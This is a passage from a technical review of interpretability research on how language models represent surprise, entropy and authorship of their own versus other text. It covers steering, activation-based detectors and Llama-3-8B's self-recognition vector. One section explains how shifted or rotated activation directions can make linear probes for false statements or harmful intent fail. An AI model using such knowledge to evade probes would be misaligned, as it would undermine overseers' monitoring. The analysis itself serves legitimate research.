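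The choice of layer could matter. Asvin G. and Lindsey also compared each curve's shape across layers, rotating one version to fit the other as closely as possible. In the base model, the shape was fairly stable from about layer 10 to layer 60. In the instruct model reading its own output, the shape changed sharply around layer 20, right next to layer 21, and then settled into a narrower stable range. But the divergence in direction also appeared at other layers when they compared the instruct model's own output with web text.

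### Replacing only the assistant's turns

As with entropy, a contrast between web text and chat answers can't show that authorship is the cause. The most informative experiment keeps the model's weights and the chat format fixed, including the role markers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reads conversations in which either it or Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller chat model, wrote the assistant's turns. The surprise directions in the two sets of conversations are still nearly orthogonal.

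Something about the answers themselves, or about how they fit their context, changes the direction along which the model represents surprise. Post-training can't have caused the difference by changing the weights, because the same instruct model read both sets of answers. The chat format alone can't have caused it either, because Qwen's answers were also in the assistant's turn.

Comparing Llama's text with that of only one other model, Qwen, is not enough to show that Llama has one representation of surprise for its own text and another for all other text. If Llama were also given answers by Gemma and Mistral models, each set of answers might have its own surprise direction, orthogonal to both Qwen's and Llama's. The direction would then vary with the kind of text, and Llama's own text would not be a special case. If instead the other models' answers all shared one direction and only Llama's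 own answers had a different one, the case for a representation tied to authorship would be much stronger.

Orthogonal directions can arise even when the author stays the same. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that the directions separating a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones are orthogonal from one task to another. Changing the subject of the question is enough to change the direction there, even though "correct" means the same thing throughout. The Qwen control keeps the format fixed, but a 3-billion-parameter model may well explain things differently, make more mistakes and use simpler words.

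Different kinds of token could also be surprising in the two sets of answers. Llama assigns high probability to most tokens in its own answers, and the few surprising ones probably come where several continuations are plausible, such as at the start of a sentence. In Qwen's answers, some surprising tokens will be words that Llama would rarely use. If the centroids partly reflect the kind of token, as the example of word beginnings suggests they may, then the surprise directions would diverge because different tokens fill the high-surprise bins. One could test this by comparing occurrences of the same token, such as "because", at low and high surprise in both sets of answers.

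Centering could also distort this comparison, though probably less than the comparison with web text. For models of this size, the entropy gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats between own and other answers is still large relative to a range of 0.93 nats.

A further control would have Llama write text under another persona, such as a pirate, and then read it as the default Assistant, so that the text is Llama's own but no longer on-policy. If the surprise direction for this text matched the one for Qwen's answers, the relevant difference would be whether the model expects the text, and authorship would matter only because a model usually expects its own text. This seems the simplest of these explanations, since Llama's entropy also depends on persona and context.

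### What one surprising token does to the next prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey first tested whether the model uses any surprise it registers without using its activations. They gave the model a fixed context and recorded the entropy $H$ of its next-token distribution. They then appended one token from that distribution, with surprise $S$, and recorded the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction. They repeated this for tokens at twenty ranks, from the most likely downwards, to vary surprise while keeping the preceding context the same. In one chat context, the appended tokens included "were", "lived" and "built".

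They ran the test on 20 chat prompts with the instruct model, and on 50 passages of web text with both the instruct and the base model. In all three conditions the results fell roughly on a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, $(S-H)/H$ is the excess surprise relative to the entropy the model started with. The slope $a$ is the strength of the response to excess surprise, and the intercept $\beta$ is the relative change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. The slope was similar in all three conditions. The intercept was close to zero on web text in both models and strongly negative in chat format.

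This example uses the illustrative values $a = 0.3$, $\beta = 0$ for web text and $\beta = -0.4$ for chat, with a starting entropy of 1 nat.

| Surprise of the appended token (nats) | Relative excess surprise | New entropy, web text | New entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.90 |

On web text, the model becomes more certain after an unsurprising token and less certain after a surprising one. A token with a surprise of exactly 1 nat leaves entropy unchanged. In chat format, the same token lowers entropy by 40%, and even a token with twice the expected surprise leaves the model slightly more certain than before. With these values, entropy stays the same only when the surprise is 2.33 nats. A negative $\beta$ thus means that the model becomes more certain as the answer gets under way, unless it encounters a quite unexpected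 token.

Rearranging the formula gives another way to read it:

$$H' \approx (1 - a + \beta)\,H + a\,S$$

With $\beta = 0$, the new entropy is a weighted average of the old entropy and the latest surprise. If the same rule applied at every token, the model's entropy would be a running average of recent surprise, with older tokens counting for less. That fits the base model's entropy on web text, which stayed level at a sampling temperature of 1 and fell at lower temperatures. With a negative $\beta$, entropy falls on average even at temperature 1.

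The rule can't hold unchanged through a long chat answer, because at the illustrative values entropy would shrink towards zero within a few tokens. The chat format may also not be what makes $\beta$ negative. In the chat condition, the appended token was always the first token of the answer, which often settles how the opening sentence will go, and chat models' uncertainty can drop steeply at that point. The web passages had no such starting point, so the experiment changed format and position together. Repeating it in the middle of chat answers would show which of them matters.

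It also does not establish why surprising tokens raise entropy. A rare word may lead into a passage that is harder for any reader to predict, which would raise the model's entropy even if the model did not track surprise.

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, found the same effect in a wider range of models, with much cruder substitutions. As a model answered a factual question, the software replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, each on 100 questions and 101 replacement words or phrases. In every model, average entropy over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.16 to 0.92 nats higher than in an undisturbed answer. Fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been switched.

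These increases show that disturbed text makes models from many families less certain, but they don't measure the response to a single surprising token. The software made a replacement each time "the" came up, and judges classed 62% to 97% of the replies as incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, so part of the increase must come from continuing text that had already broken down. Cetoli also compared the eight-token windows with the average over a whole clean answer, so differences between early and late parts of an answer may contribute.

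### Steering along the surprise and entropy directions

Steering tests the internal signal more directly, because the tokens stay the same and only the activations change. To steer towards a bin with centroid $c_b$, one adds a fraction $f$ of its displacement from the mean centroid $\bar c$:

$$h \leftarrow h + f\,(c_b - \bar c)$$

Asvin G. and Lindsey steered activations at layers 0 to 39 with $f = 0.5$. Steering towards the centroids of high-surprise bins raised output entropy, and steering towards those of low-surprise bins lowered it. This held at several levels of starting entropy, whether the centroids came from the model's own output or from the base model.

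Arbitrary interference would not easily explain why entropy moved both ways. Adding an arbitrary vector to forty layers might well disrupt the model and make it less certain, but it is much less likely to make the model more certain whenever the vector points towards low surprise. The result also weakens the worry that the curves only sort tokens by kind, since the directions affect uncertainty as a surprise signal should. The directions may still carry other information.

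Steering along the entropy directions had almost no effect on output entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey steered towards the 20 bins for $H_{t+1}$ in the model's own output, which ran from 0 to 0.93 nats, and measured entropy on eight chat contexts and eight web passages. Across that range, output entropy changed by 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. If the model used this direction to set its uncertainty, steering from one end of the range to the other should have changed output entropy by about 0.93 nats. Steering along the surprise directions over a comparable range did change entropy by roughly that much.

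A researcher can read the model's uncertainty from a direction that has little influence on that uncertainty. This is common with probes. A direction may correlate with a quantity without affecting it, because both depend on the same earlier computation.

The two steering experiments used different settings, however. For entropy, $f$ was 1.5, three times as large as for surprise, but steering covered only layers 4 to 20. It left out layers 21 to 39, which come just after the depth at which the curves for the model's own output change shape, and entropy directions might have a larger effect there. The gap between 0.93 and 0.04 nats is wide enough that the different settings probably don't overturn the result, but steering both at the same layers and strength would be a fairer comparison.

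Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that it is unclear how a surprise signal in the lower half of the network changes the output. Entropy neurons in the final layer are one candidate for the last step. Stolfo and colleagues tested one of these neurons in GPT-2 Small on sequences in which the same 200 tokens appeared twice. Limiting the neuron to its average activation cut entropy by up to 70%, so it had been making the model less certain on repeated text, where copying makes the next token easy to predict. Its activity therefore depends on how predictable the text has become. The experiment leaves open whether surprise signals in a model like Llama act through such neurons, though Llama's explicit judgments about whether its answer was prefilled do not rely on the surprise directions.

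### A rotated direction and a shifted average

For somebody who trains probes, a change in the direction of surprise matters in a different way from a change in the average activation. Write the activation at a token as

$$h = \mu + s\,u + e$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for a given kind of text, $s$ is how far the token's surprise lies above or below the average for that text, $u$ is the surprise direction, and $e$ is everything else. A rotation changes $u$. A shift changes $\mu$. Because $s$ and $e$ average to zero, the mean score of a linear probe $w$ is $w^\top \mu$, which a pure rotation leaves unchanged.

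In an invented two-dimensional example, a probe is trained to detect surprise in web text, where the surprise direction is horizontal. The probe therefore reads the horizontal coordinate, and two tokens score −1 and +1 with a threshold at 0. If the direction is vertical in the model's own text, both tokens score 0. No threshold can separate them, so the probe needs retraining on the new text. If instead the direction stays horizontal and the average activation moves 3 units to the right, the tokens score 2 and 4. Their order is still correct, but the probe classifies both as surprising unless the threshold is moved to 3.

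Most probes are meant to detect something other than surprise, such as false statements or harmful intent. A shift with a component along $w$ moves such a probe's scores up or down across the whole text. The rotation of the surprise direction matters only if the probe partly relies on surprise, which it might if false statements in its training data were also harder for the model to predict. On text where surprise lies along another direction, the probe would lose that part of its signal and separate true from false statements less well, even though its average score stayed the same.

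The activations can do both at once. Persona prompts shift the average, and G. found that the size of this shift tracks the change in Llama's predictions at layers throughout the network, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. But those averages come from system prompts, so they don't show how another author's text affects the average. The surprise curves don't show this either, because centering each curve on its own mean removes $\mu$ before the comparison. The cosine and CKA values would be the same however far the average activation had shifted, if at all.

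## Writing style in the activations of a model that reads machine and human text

Research on detecting machine-written text has found that a model's average activation differs between human and machine text, even when the model wrote neither. This difference complicates any study that compares a model's own answers with human ones, because the model's answers are both machine-written and written by the model being studied.

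Three contrasts should be treated separately. The first is between text written by people and text written by language models. The second is between text from one chat model and text from another. The third is between the reading model's own text and all external text, which comes from people and many other models. Only a difference in activations that separates the model's own text from all of this external text would involve the self.

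### Human against machine

*RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector in which the base model Llama-3.1-8B only reads the texts. The machine texts came from ChatGPT, Claude-instant, Google's PaLM and Llama-2-70B, and were paired with human texts. Both kinds included academic writing, news, stories and online reviews. On 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B's activations for machine and human text were very similar over roughly the first 20 tokens and in the lowest 11 layers. They diverged later in the text and in higher layers, with higher activations overall on machine text.

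To build the detector, Chen and colleagues passed 512 pairs through the model and kept the vectors from the last tenth of each text at every layer. They subtracted the human vectors from the machine vectors and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This gave one direction $P_l$ for each of the $L$ layers. A text of $n$ tokens then gets the score

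$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_i^{(l)} \cdot P_l$$

The threshold is the value that maximizes the share of machine texts caught minus the share of human texts wrongly flagged.

This is the score of a linear probe on a text's mean activation, averaged over layers, so if human and machine texts get different scores, their mean activations must differ.

The published formula does not specify whether the detector centers its differences, meaning that it subtracts their average, as principal component analysis usually does first. Centering would remove the average difference, which a detector needs. Suppose two pairs differ by $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. In both, the machine text lies 3 units further to the right, but after centering only the vertical differences remain, and the method would pick a useless direction. The detector's accuracy suggests that the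 chosen directions do capture the average shift.

Human texts mostly scored between −2 and 2, and machine texts between 0 and 8. Such overlap is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector's AUROC averaged about 96% when the same model had written the machine texts for training and testing, and about 93% when a different model had written the test texts. Directions fitted on ChatGPT's text gave 99.8% on more text by ChatGPT but only 85.0% on text by Claude-instant. The AUROC was also lower for short texts, at 84% for 64 tokens compared with 93% for 256.

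Llama-3.1-8B had written none of this text. Llama-2-70B is an older relative, but the detector did just as well on ChatGPT's text, so the relation between the two Llama models doesn't explain the result. A probe could therefore separate a model's own answers from human ones without detecting that the model wrote them, because machine text in general produces different activations from human text.

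The difference is clearer in some models than in others. Of the 18 models that Chen and colleagues tested as readers, the small Phi-2 nearly matched Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-Neo-2.7B performed at chance. The same token generally scored higher in machine text than in human text, so the directions don't just count words that are common in machine text. But each token's vector also carries information from the preceding tokens, so typical machine wording earlier in the text could raise the score of an ordinary word.

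### Steering the reader

A second detector shows how much the two classes overlap in ordinary activations, and how much an intervention can reduce that overlap. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, also used Llama-3.1-8B as the reader. They averaged the last quarter of the tokens over the top eight layers and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a vector $f(x)$ for each text $x$. With $\mu_1$ as the mean direction for machine text and $\mu_0$ for human text, the score is

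$$(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^{\top} f(x)$$

When they fitted these directions on ChatGPT's text without steering, the human and machine scores overlapped by 14% on text by Claude-instant and 18% on text by PaLM. They then trained a single vector $v$ to separate the human and machine classes and added it to every token's activations at layer 11, leaving the model's weights unchanged. With steering, AUROC was between 98.3% and 100% for every combination of training and test generator.

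It may seem odd that adding the same vector to human and machine texts can separate them. If the rest of the network were a linear map $A$, it could not, since

$$A(h_{\text{machine}} + v) - A(h_{\text{human}} + v) = A(h_{\text{machine}} - h_{\text{human}})$$

The gain must come from nonlinear steps, such as the MLPs, attention and normalization, that respond differently to the two kinds of text after $v$ shifts their activations. So the near-perfect figures measure how strongly the upper layers can be made to respond to the difference. A probe on an unmodified model would be limited by the overlap of 14% to 18%.

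The results also depended on which model read the text. Averaged over the four training sets, AUROC exceeded 99.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B but was only 69% with Mistral-7B and 77% with Gemma-2-9B. The much smaller OPT-2.7B also did very well, so size doesn't explain the difference. A shift measured in Llama may be weaker in another model of the same size, or lie along directions that are harder for a detector to use.

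### A model's own summaries

In both detectors, the reader and the writers were different models, but in *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) each model read its own text. Four chat models summarized 8,192 short BBC news articles in one or two sentences, and each then read its own summaries and the BBC's human-written ones. The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens at a middle layer and fitted a linear classifier.

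AUROC was at least 98.6% for all four models without the article in the context, and at least 99.8% with it. A separate classifier makes the decision and nobody asks the model who wrote the summary, though the paper calls this self-recognition. The design also compares the model's own text only with human text, so the classifier could succeed by detecting machine text in general.

A further test suggests that it mostly does. Ardoin and colleagues kept each classifier fixed and replaced the model's own summaries with those of another model. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

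| Reader, trained on its own summaries | Ministral-3-8B's summaries | Llama-3.1-8B's | Llama-3.2-3B's | Llama-3.2-1B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.9 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.6 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.1 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 97.7 |

The classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries did slightly better on Ministral's text than on Llama's own. A classifier that responded only to the reader's own writing would class other models' summaries with the human ones, and its accuracy on them would drop to about half. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the activations capture model-specific traces that other models only partly share. The Ministral row fits that conclusion better than the Llama rows do. If half the test summaries were human and the Ministral classifier got all of those right, it labeled about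 62% of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries as machine text.

Length may explain part of the drop in the Ministral row. Human summaries averaged 26 tokens, the Llama models' 27 to 31, and Ministral's 44. A classifier that had learned to associate longer summaries with machines would rate Llama's as closer to human. But length was not essential overall. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when the researchers lowercased everything, removed punctuation and kept only pairs of nearly equal length.

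The classifier seems to rely mostly on wording. For Llama-3.1-8B without the article, AUROC at the lowest layer was only 1.8 points below that at the best layer. At the lowest layer, vectors have had little chance to combine information across positions, so their average mostly reflects which tokens the summary contains. The model has also hardly begun to form its prediction of the next token, which surprise depends on. All the human summaries came from the BBC, so the classifier may partly have learned the BBC's house style and might score summaries written in other styles as less human.

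### One chat model against another

Chat models write differently enough that a classifier can usually identify which one wrote a text from the text alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a text classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It was correct 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.3% among four smaller open chat models, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral.

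To find out what gives a model away, they removed or rewrote parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier receives | Five large chat models (chance 20%) | Four open chat models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% |
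| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |

Much of the accuracy in identifying models comes from word choice, even without word order. ChatGPT favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on", and used "the", "and" and "of" less often than the other models. Openings also differ enough that the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. ChatGPT often added headers and put the key points of a list in bold, while many of Claude's answers had neither. For the open models, accuracy was still 91.4% when prompts asked for plain text and 93.0% when they set a limit of 100 words.

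GPT-4o mini wrote all the paraphrases and translations, so every rewritten answer took on the same model's habits. Accuracy still stayed above 90%, which suggests that models also differ in what they include, how much detail they give and how they arrange it. Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to meaning, but a paraphrase can also preserve length, paragraphing and the order of points. The summaries, which discard most of those features, lowered accuracy by almost 40 points.

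Paraphrasing human text with a model can also give it machine style. This happened when Ardoin and colleagues paraphrased both human and machine texts, so their activation-based detector did worse than when they paraphrased only the machine texts. A researcher who paraphrases human answers to remove stylistic differences may end up comparing two sets of machine text.

These fingerprints are all available in the tokens, though a model reading the text might not represent all of them along directions that a probe would find. A probe trained on Llama's activations to separate Llama's answers from Qwen's could learn openings and list formats, so its success would not show that Llama treats its own answers as its own.

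### This model against all others

Style is hard to exclude because models acquire it from training data, so different models can have similar styles and copies of one model can have different styles. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% before. In a second test, they trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

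A probe for a model's own text can also misclassify text from writers that were missing from its training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of training, their classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A probe for ChatGPT's own text that made the same errors would label most of Grok's answers as self-generated.

A convincing test would involve training the probe to distinguish the model's own text from text by people and many other models, then trying it on text from models left out of the training data. The hardest case would be a different model fine-tuned on the first model's answers. If the probe classified that model's text as self-generated, it would be detecting a shared style. None of the four studies included this test.

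Two copies of a model with identical weights can also leave different traces in their text. In another experiment, Ardoin and colleagues added a different random vector to the middle layer of each copy while it wrote. Each vector was 99.7% zeros, with about 12 nonzero entries among Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. The same model then read the texts without any added vector, and a small neural network classified its activations by which copy had written the text.

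The classifier was right about 99.1% of whole texts, and 89.3% after a strong paraphrase. Checking which of the two vectors the activations pointed towards, with no trained classifier, was 84.6% accurate. The reader receives only tokens, so the vector must have influenced the choice of words. Those words then moved the reader's activations partly in the same direction, which means reading can recreate some of the internal state in which a text was written.

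The trace did not carry over between architectures. A classifier trained on Llama's activations did little better than chance on texts written by a steered Ministral model. This is not very surprising, because a given coordinate has no common meaning in two separately trained networks. Text written without steering could carry a similar trace if a model's usual activations lead it to write words that produce similar activations when it reads them again. A model's activations would then differ between its own text and other text, but the experiment tested only artificial vectors.

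### Can style be separated from surprise?

A model's own style consists, by definition, of choices to which it gives high probability, so text in that style usually has low surprisal for the model. To separate style from surprisal, an experiment has to change one while holding the other constant.

Ardoin and colleagues tried to separate each model's summaries from human ones in two ways, with an activation classifier and with perplexity alone. Both methods worked when the source article was in the context, but only the classifier worked without it.

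| Model | Classifier, with article | Perplexity, with article | Classifier, without article | Perplexity, without article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 99.7% | 99.99% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.96% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

Without the article, the names and events in a summary are hard to predict, whether a model or a person wrote it. A model's own summary therefore loses the advantage in predictability that it has in its original context. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity then separated the two kinds of summary no better than chance. For Ministral, the human summary had the lower perplexity in about 68% of random pairings. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that Ministral had seen some of the BBC text in training. In both models the activations still separated the summaries almost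 perfectly, so the classifier can't have relied on low perplexity.

The experiment does not fully control for surprise. Two texts with token surprises of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 2, 0, 2 nats have the same perplexity, but a classifier could respond to the difference in pattern. An AUROC near 50% means only that neither group tends to have higher perplexity. A stricter control would match each human summary with a machine summary of equal perplexity. Still, the high accuracy at the lowest layer makes wording the more likely explanation.

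Chen and colleagues used another way to change how surprising the text was. They applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, so the generating model chooses less likely tokens more often. They compared their detector with Binoculars, which relies on perplexity measured with two related models. The table shows AUROC with and without the penalty.

| Writers and sampling | Perplexity detector, off | Perplexity detector, on | Activation detector, off | Activation detector, on |
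|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, top token always | 99.5% | 91.5% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Chat models, sampled | 99.2% | 77.7% | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Other models, top token always | 99.5% | 79.5% | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| Other models, sampled | 88.1% | 50.1% | 72.6% | 82.0% |

In the last row, perplexity no longer helped identify machine text, while the activation detector improved. So the activations carry information about machine authorship that perplexity doesn't capture. But the penalty also changes style by making the generating model avoid its usual words, and the detector may have improved because of the resulting odd wording.

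Changing the sampling temperature should have the opposite effect, changing how surprising the text is but few of the writer's habits. Sun and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer at five temperatures from 0 to 1 and trained a classifier to tell the answers apart. Its accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing, and far lower than when it was distinguishing different models. So temperature hardly changes recognizable style. But it may also have had little effect on surprise, because a chat model that is nearly certain of most tokens will choose the same ones at any of these temperatures.

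The cleanest way to hold style fixed is to keep every token and change only what comes before it. G. did this in the persona experiment, where Llama assigned the same answers lower probability, meaning greater surprise, under a generic prompt than under the matching one. Recording activations on the answers in both conditions would show how far surprise alone changes them, apart from the direct influence of the prompt. Ardoin and colleagues' summaries allow a similar comparison because each appears with and without the article. If a classifier trained in one condition also worked in the other, it would be detecting a style direction that doesn't change with surprise.

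## How Llama-3-8B recognizes its own writing

Self-recognition is a model's ability to read a text and answer a question about who wrote it, with better accuracy than chance. A model may lack this ability even if a classifier can separate its summaries from human ones by reading its activations. Earlier tests recorded only models' answers and disagreed on whether models can recognize their own writing. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024), an ICLR 2025 paper, examines what happens inside a model as it does this task.

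### Recognizing one's own answer or picking the best one

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B-chat could recognize their own summaries of news articles. Each model had to pick its own summary from a pair in which the other was by a person or another model. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones, but not from other models'. When the models saw one summary and had to say whether they had written it, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and even GPT-4 rarely said yes, including for summaries it had written.

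Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* that models asked to find their own answer pick the one they consider best, whoever wrote it. They had ten models write "security questions" whose answers would later help each model recognize itself. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to find its own answer among two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's in 88% of pairs, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's in only 30%. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 usually mistook the stronger model's answer for its own. The ten models ranked each other's answers in roughly the same order, and the pattern barely changed when they were asked which answer they preferred.

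A strong model can score well on a paired test without recognizing its own writing, by picking the better text, which is usually its own. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models that wrote summaries, so this may explain part of its 73.5% score, but probably not all of it. A model that judged by quality should do better against a weaker model's summaries, but GPT-4 did no better against Llama 2's summaries than against GPT-3.5's.

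### Paired texts, single texts and length

Ackerman and Panickssery tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets. In three (CNN/DailyMail, XSUM and Dolly), the model summarized news or Wikipedia articles or extracted information from them, and people had done the same tasks. In the fourth, SAD, the model continued passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU AI Act, and its version was compared with the real continuation.

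The paired test showed the model two texts labeled 1 and 2, along with the source article and the writing instructions. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the score was the share of presentations in which the model gave the label of its own text the higher probability. Llama did surprisingly well at first, distinguishing its own text from human text on all four datasets and from other models' text on all but SAD.

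Llama-3-8B relied heavily on length to recognize its own writing. Its summaries in CNN and XSUM were typically about 1.5 times as long as the human ones. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same number of characters, the model lost most of its ability to tell its own text from that of other AI models, though it could still rule out text by the base model, which was sometimes garbled. It could still tell its text from human text, but mostly less well than before. On Dolly, its score against human text rose because the human answers there were longer than the model's, so relying on length had led it to wrong answers.

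So when this model outputs "I wrote this", it mostly seems to be detecting that a chat model wrote the text. Ackerman and Panickssery expected something like this, since similar post-training gives chat models similar habits. They also point out that length may not be purely a confound. The base model used length too, but it classified longer texts as someone else's even though its own were longer, while the chat model correctly classified longer texts as its own. If the chat model has information about its tendency to write at length, then trimming the texts removes a real basis for self-recognition as well as a shortcut.

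The single-text test is harder because the model sees only one text and has nothing to compare it with. It answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it wrote the text. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one. Guessing also gives 50% here. Because the score only compares these two probabilities, a model that answers "No" to everything could still do well.

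| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model, no article or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Dolly | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |
| Quora answers | not reported | not reported | 62.3% |

The chat model beats chance on three of the four original datasets, all but Dolly, though its scores are modest. The base model doesn't beat chance on any of them. The last column shows that the model needs the article and the instructions to recognize its own short summaries. Without them, it did significantly worse than chance on XSUM, where each summary is a single sentence of 20 to 30 words. The text alone was enough on SAD and the Quora answers, which run to about 400 tokens.

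Context may help because the model can use it to predict what it would write and compare the text with that prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a related mechanism, in which a model checks its earlier intentions against the text produced. But here the text arrives in a new conversation, so the model would have to form any intention again from the article and the instructions.

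The 40.6% on XSUM is far below the 99% AUROC that Ardoin and colleagues' activation classifier reached for a closely related Llama model, also without the article. The two figures are roughly comparable because both measure how often the model's own text ranks above a human one, and the human summaries came from the BBC in both cases. The activations apparently contain far more information about who wrote a text than the model uses when someone asks it.

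### Building the vector

To find out what the model does use, Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction in the residual stream that differs between correct "I wrote this" and correct "someone else wrote this" judgments. They started with 734 pairs of model and human texts that the model had judged correctly and with high confidence in the single-text test. They then asked it a new question about each text, with answers such as "A) Someone else, B) Me", and varied the wording and which letter meant "me". The model answered about 68% of these correctly. They computed the direction from only the 290 pairs in which it was right about both texts.

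For each pair they recorded the activations at the last ten tokens before the answer, at every layer, and averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{290}\sum_{i=1}^{290}\left(h_i^{\text{self}} - h_i^{\text{other}}\right)$$

This average might still contain something trivial, such as a preference for the letter B or for the word "I". So they built a second vector $n$, of length 1, from simple prompts that made the model output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words like "me" and "someone". They then removed the part of $v$ that lay along it:

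$$v' = v - (v \cdot n)\,n$$

For example, if $v$ were $(3, 4)$ and $n$ pointed along the horizontal axis, $v'$ would be $(0, 4)$. The self-recognition vector is $v'$ scaled to length 1, and there is a separate one for each layer and token position.

The removal left some preference for the first answer or its letter. In one informal check, the model had to pick the Roman numeral for one from "A) V" and "B) I". It normally chose B, but switched to A when the vector was added.

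A second problem comes from the selection of pairs. In all 290 pairs, the model correctly claimed the text it wrote and disclaimed the human text. Averaging over these pairs therefore can't separate features of self-written text from the decision to claim a text. Separating them would require cases where the model was wrong, for example to compare the self-written texts it claimed with those it disclaimed.

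The vector seems to concern authorship or selfhood broadly. Ackerman and Panickssery translated it into vocabulary tokens with the Tuned Lens, a tool that estimates which words a middle-layer vector would lead the model to predict. One direction along the vector gave words like "my", "I" and "match", and the opposite direction gave "their", "different" and "other". Vectors built separately from each summary dataset were similar to one another, with cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, but their cosines with the SAD vector were only about 0.5. That is far higher than unrelated directions would give in 4,096 dimensions, but low enough that much of each vector could reflect features specific to its kind of text.

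### Changing the verdict

When Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector at moderate strength at layers 14 to 16 of 32, the model labeled every text as its own, and when they subtracted it, the model labeled none as its own. Steering at earlier layers had little effect or produced garbled output, and the effect fell off quickly after layer 16.

Steering also worked in open conversation. When shown a news passage about election lawsuits and asked who wrote it, the unsteered model guessed a journalist, while the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Steering could also make the model say that it was Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot. So the vector represents something broader than authorship, closer to "this is me". But it doesn't make the model more agreeable in general. On an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names, adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect, and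 subtracting it had a modest effect only at high strength.

Steering shows what a vector can do when someone adds it, which may differ from what the model does with it on its own. To test that, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector from the activations at layer 16, at the token where the answer forms:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v')\,v'$$

Removing this direction lowered the chat model's rate of claiming authorship from about 50% to under 30% on three datasets. It had no effect on the control tasks or on the base model. The chat model therefore relies on this direction when it claims to have written a text.

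Whether the model relies on it to tell texts apart is less clear, because the model labeled fewer texts as its own regardless of who had written them. Suppose a model labels 60% of its own texts and 40% of human texts as its own, and an intervention lowers these rates to 35% and 15%. The model now labels half as many texts as its own, but the gap is still 20 points. Such an intervention changes how readily the model labels texts as its own and may leave its ability to tell them apart intact. Comparing the single-text scores before and after removal would have been a better test.

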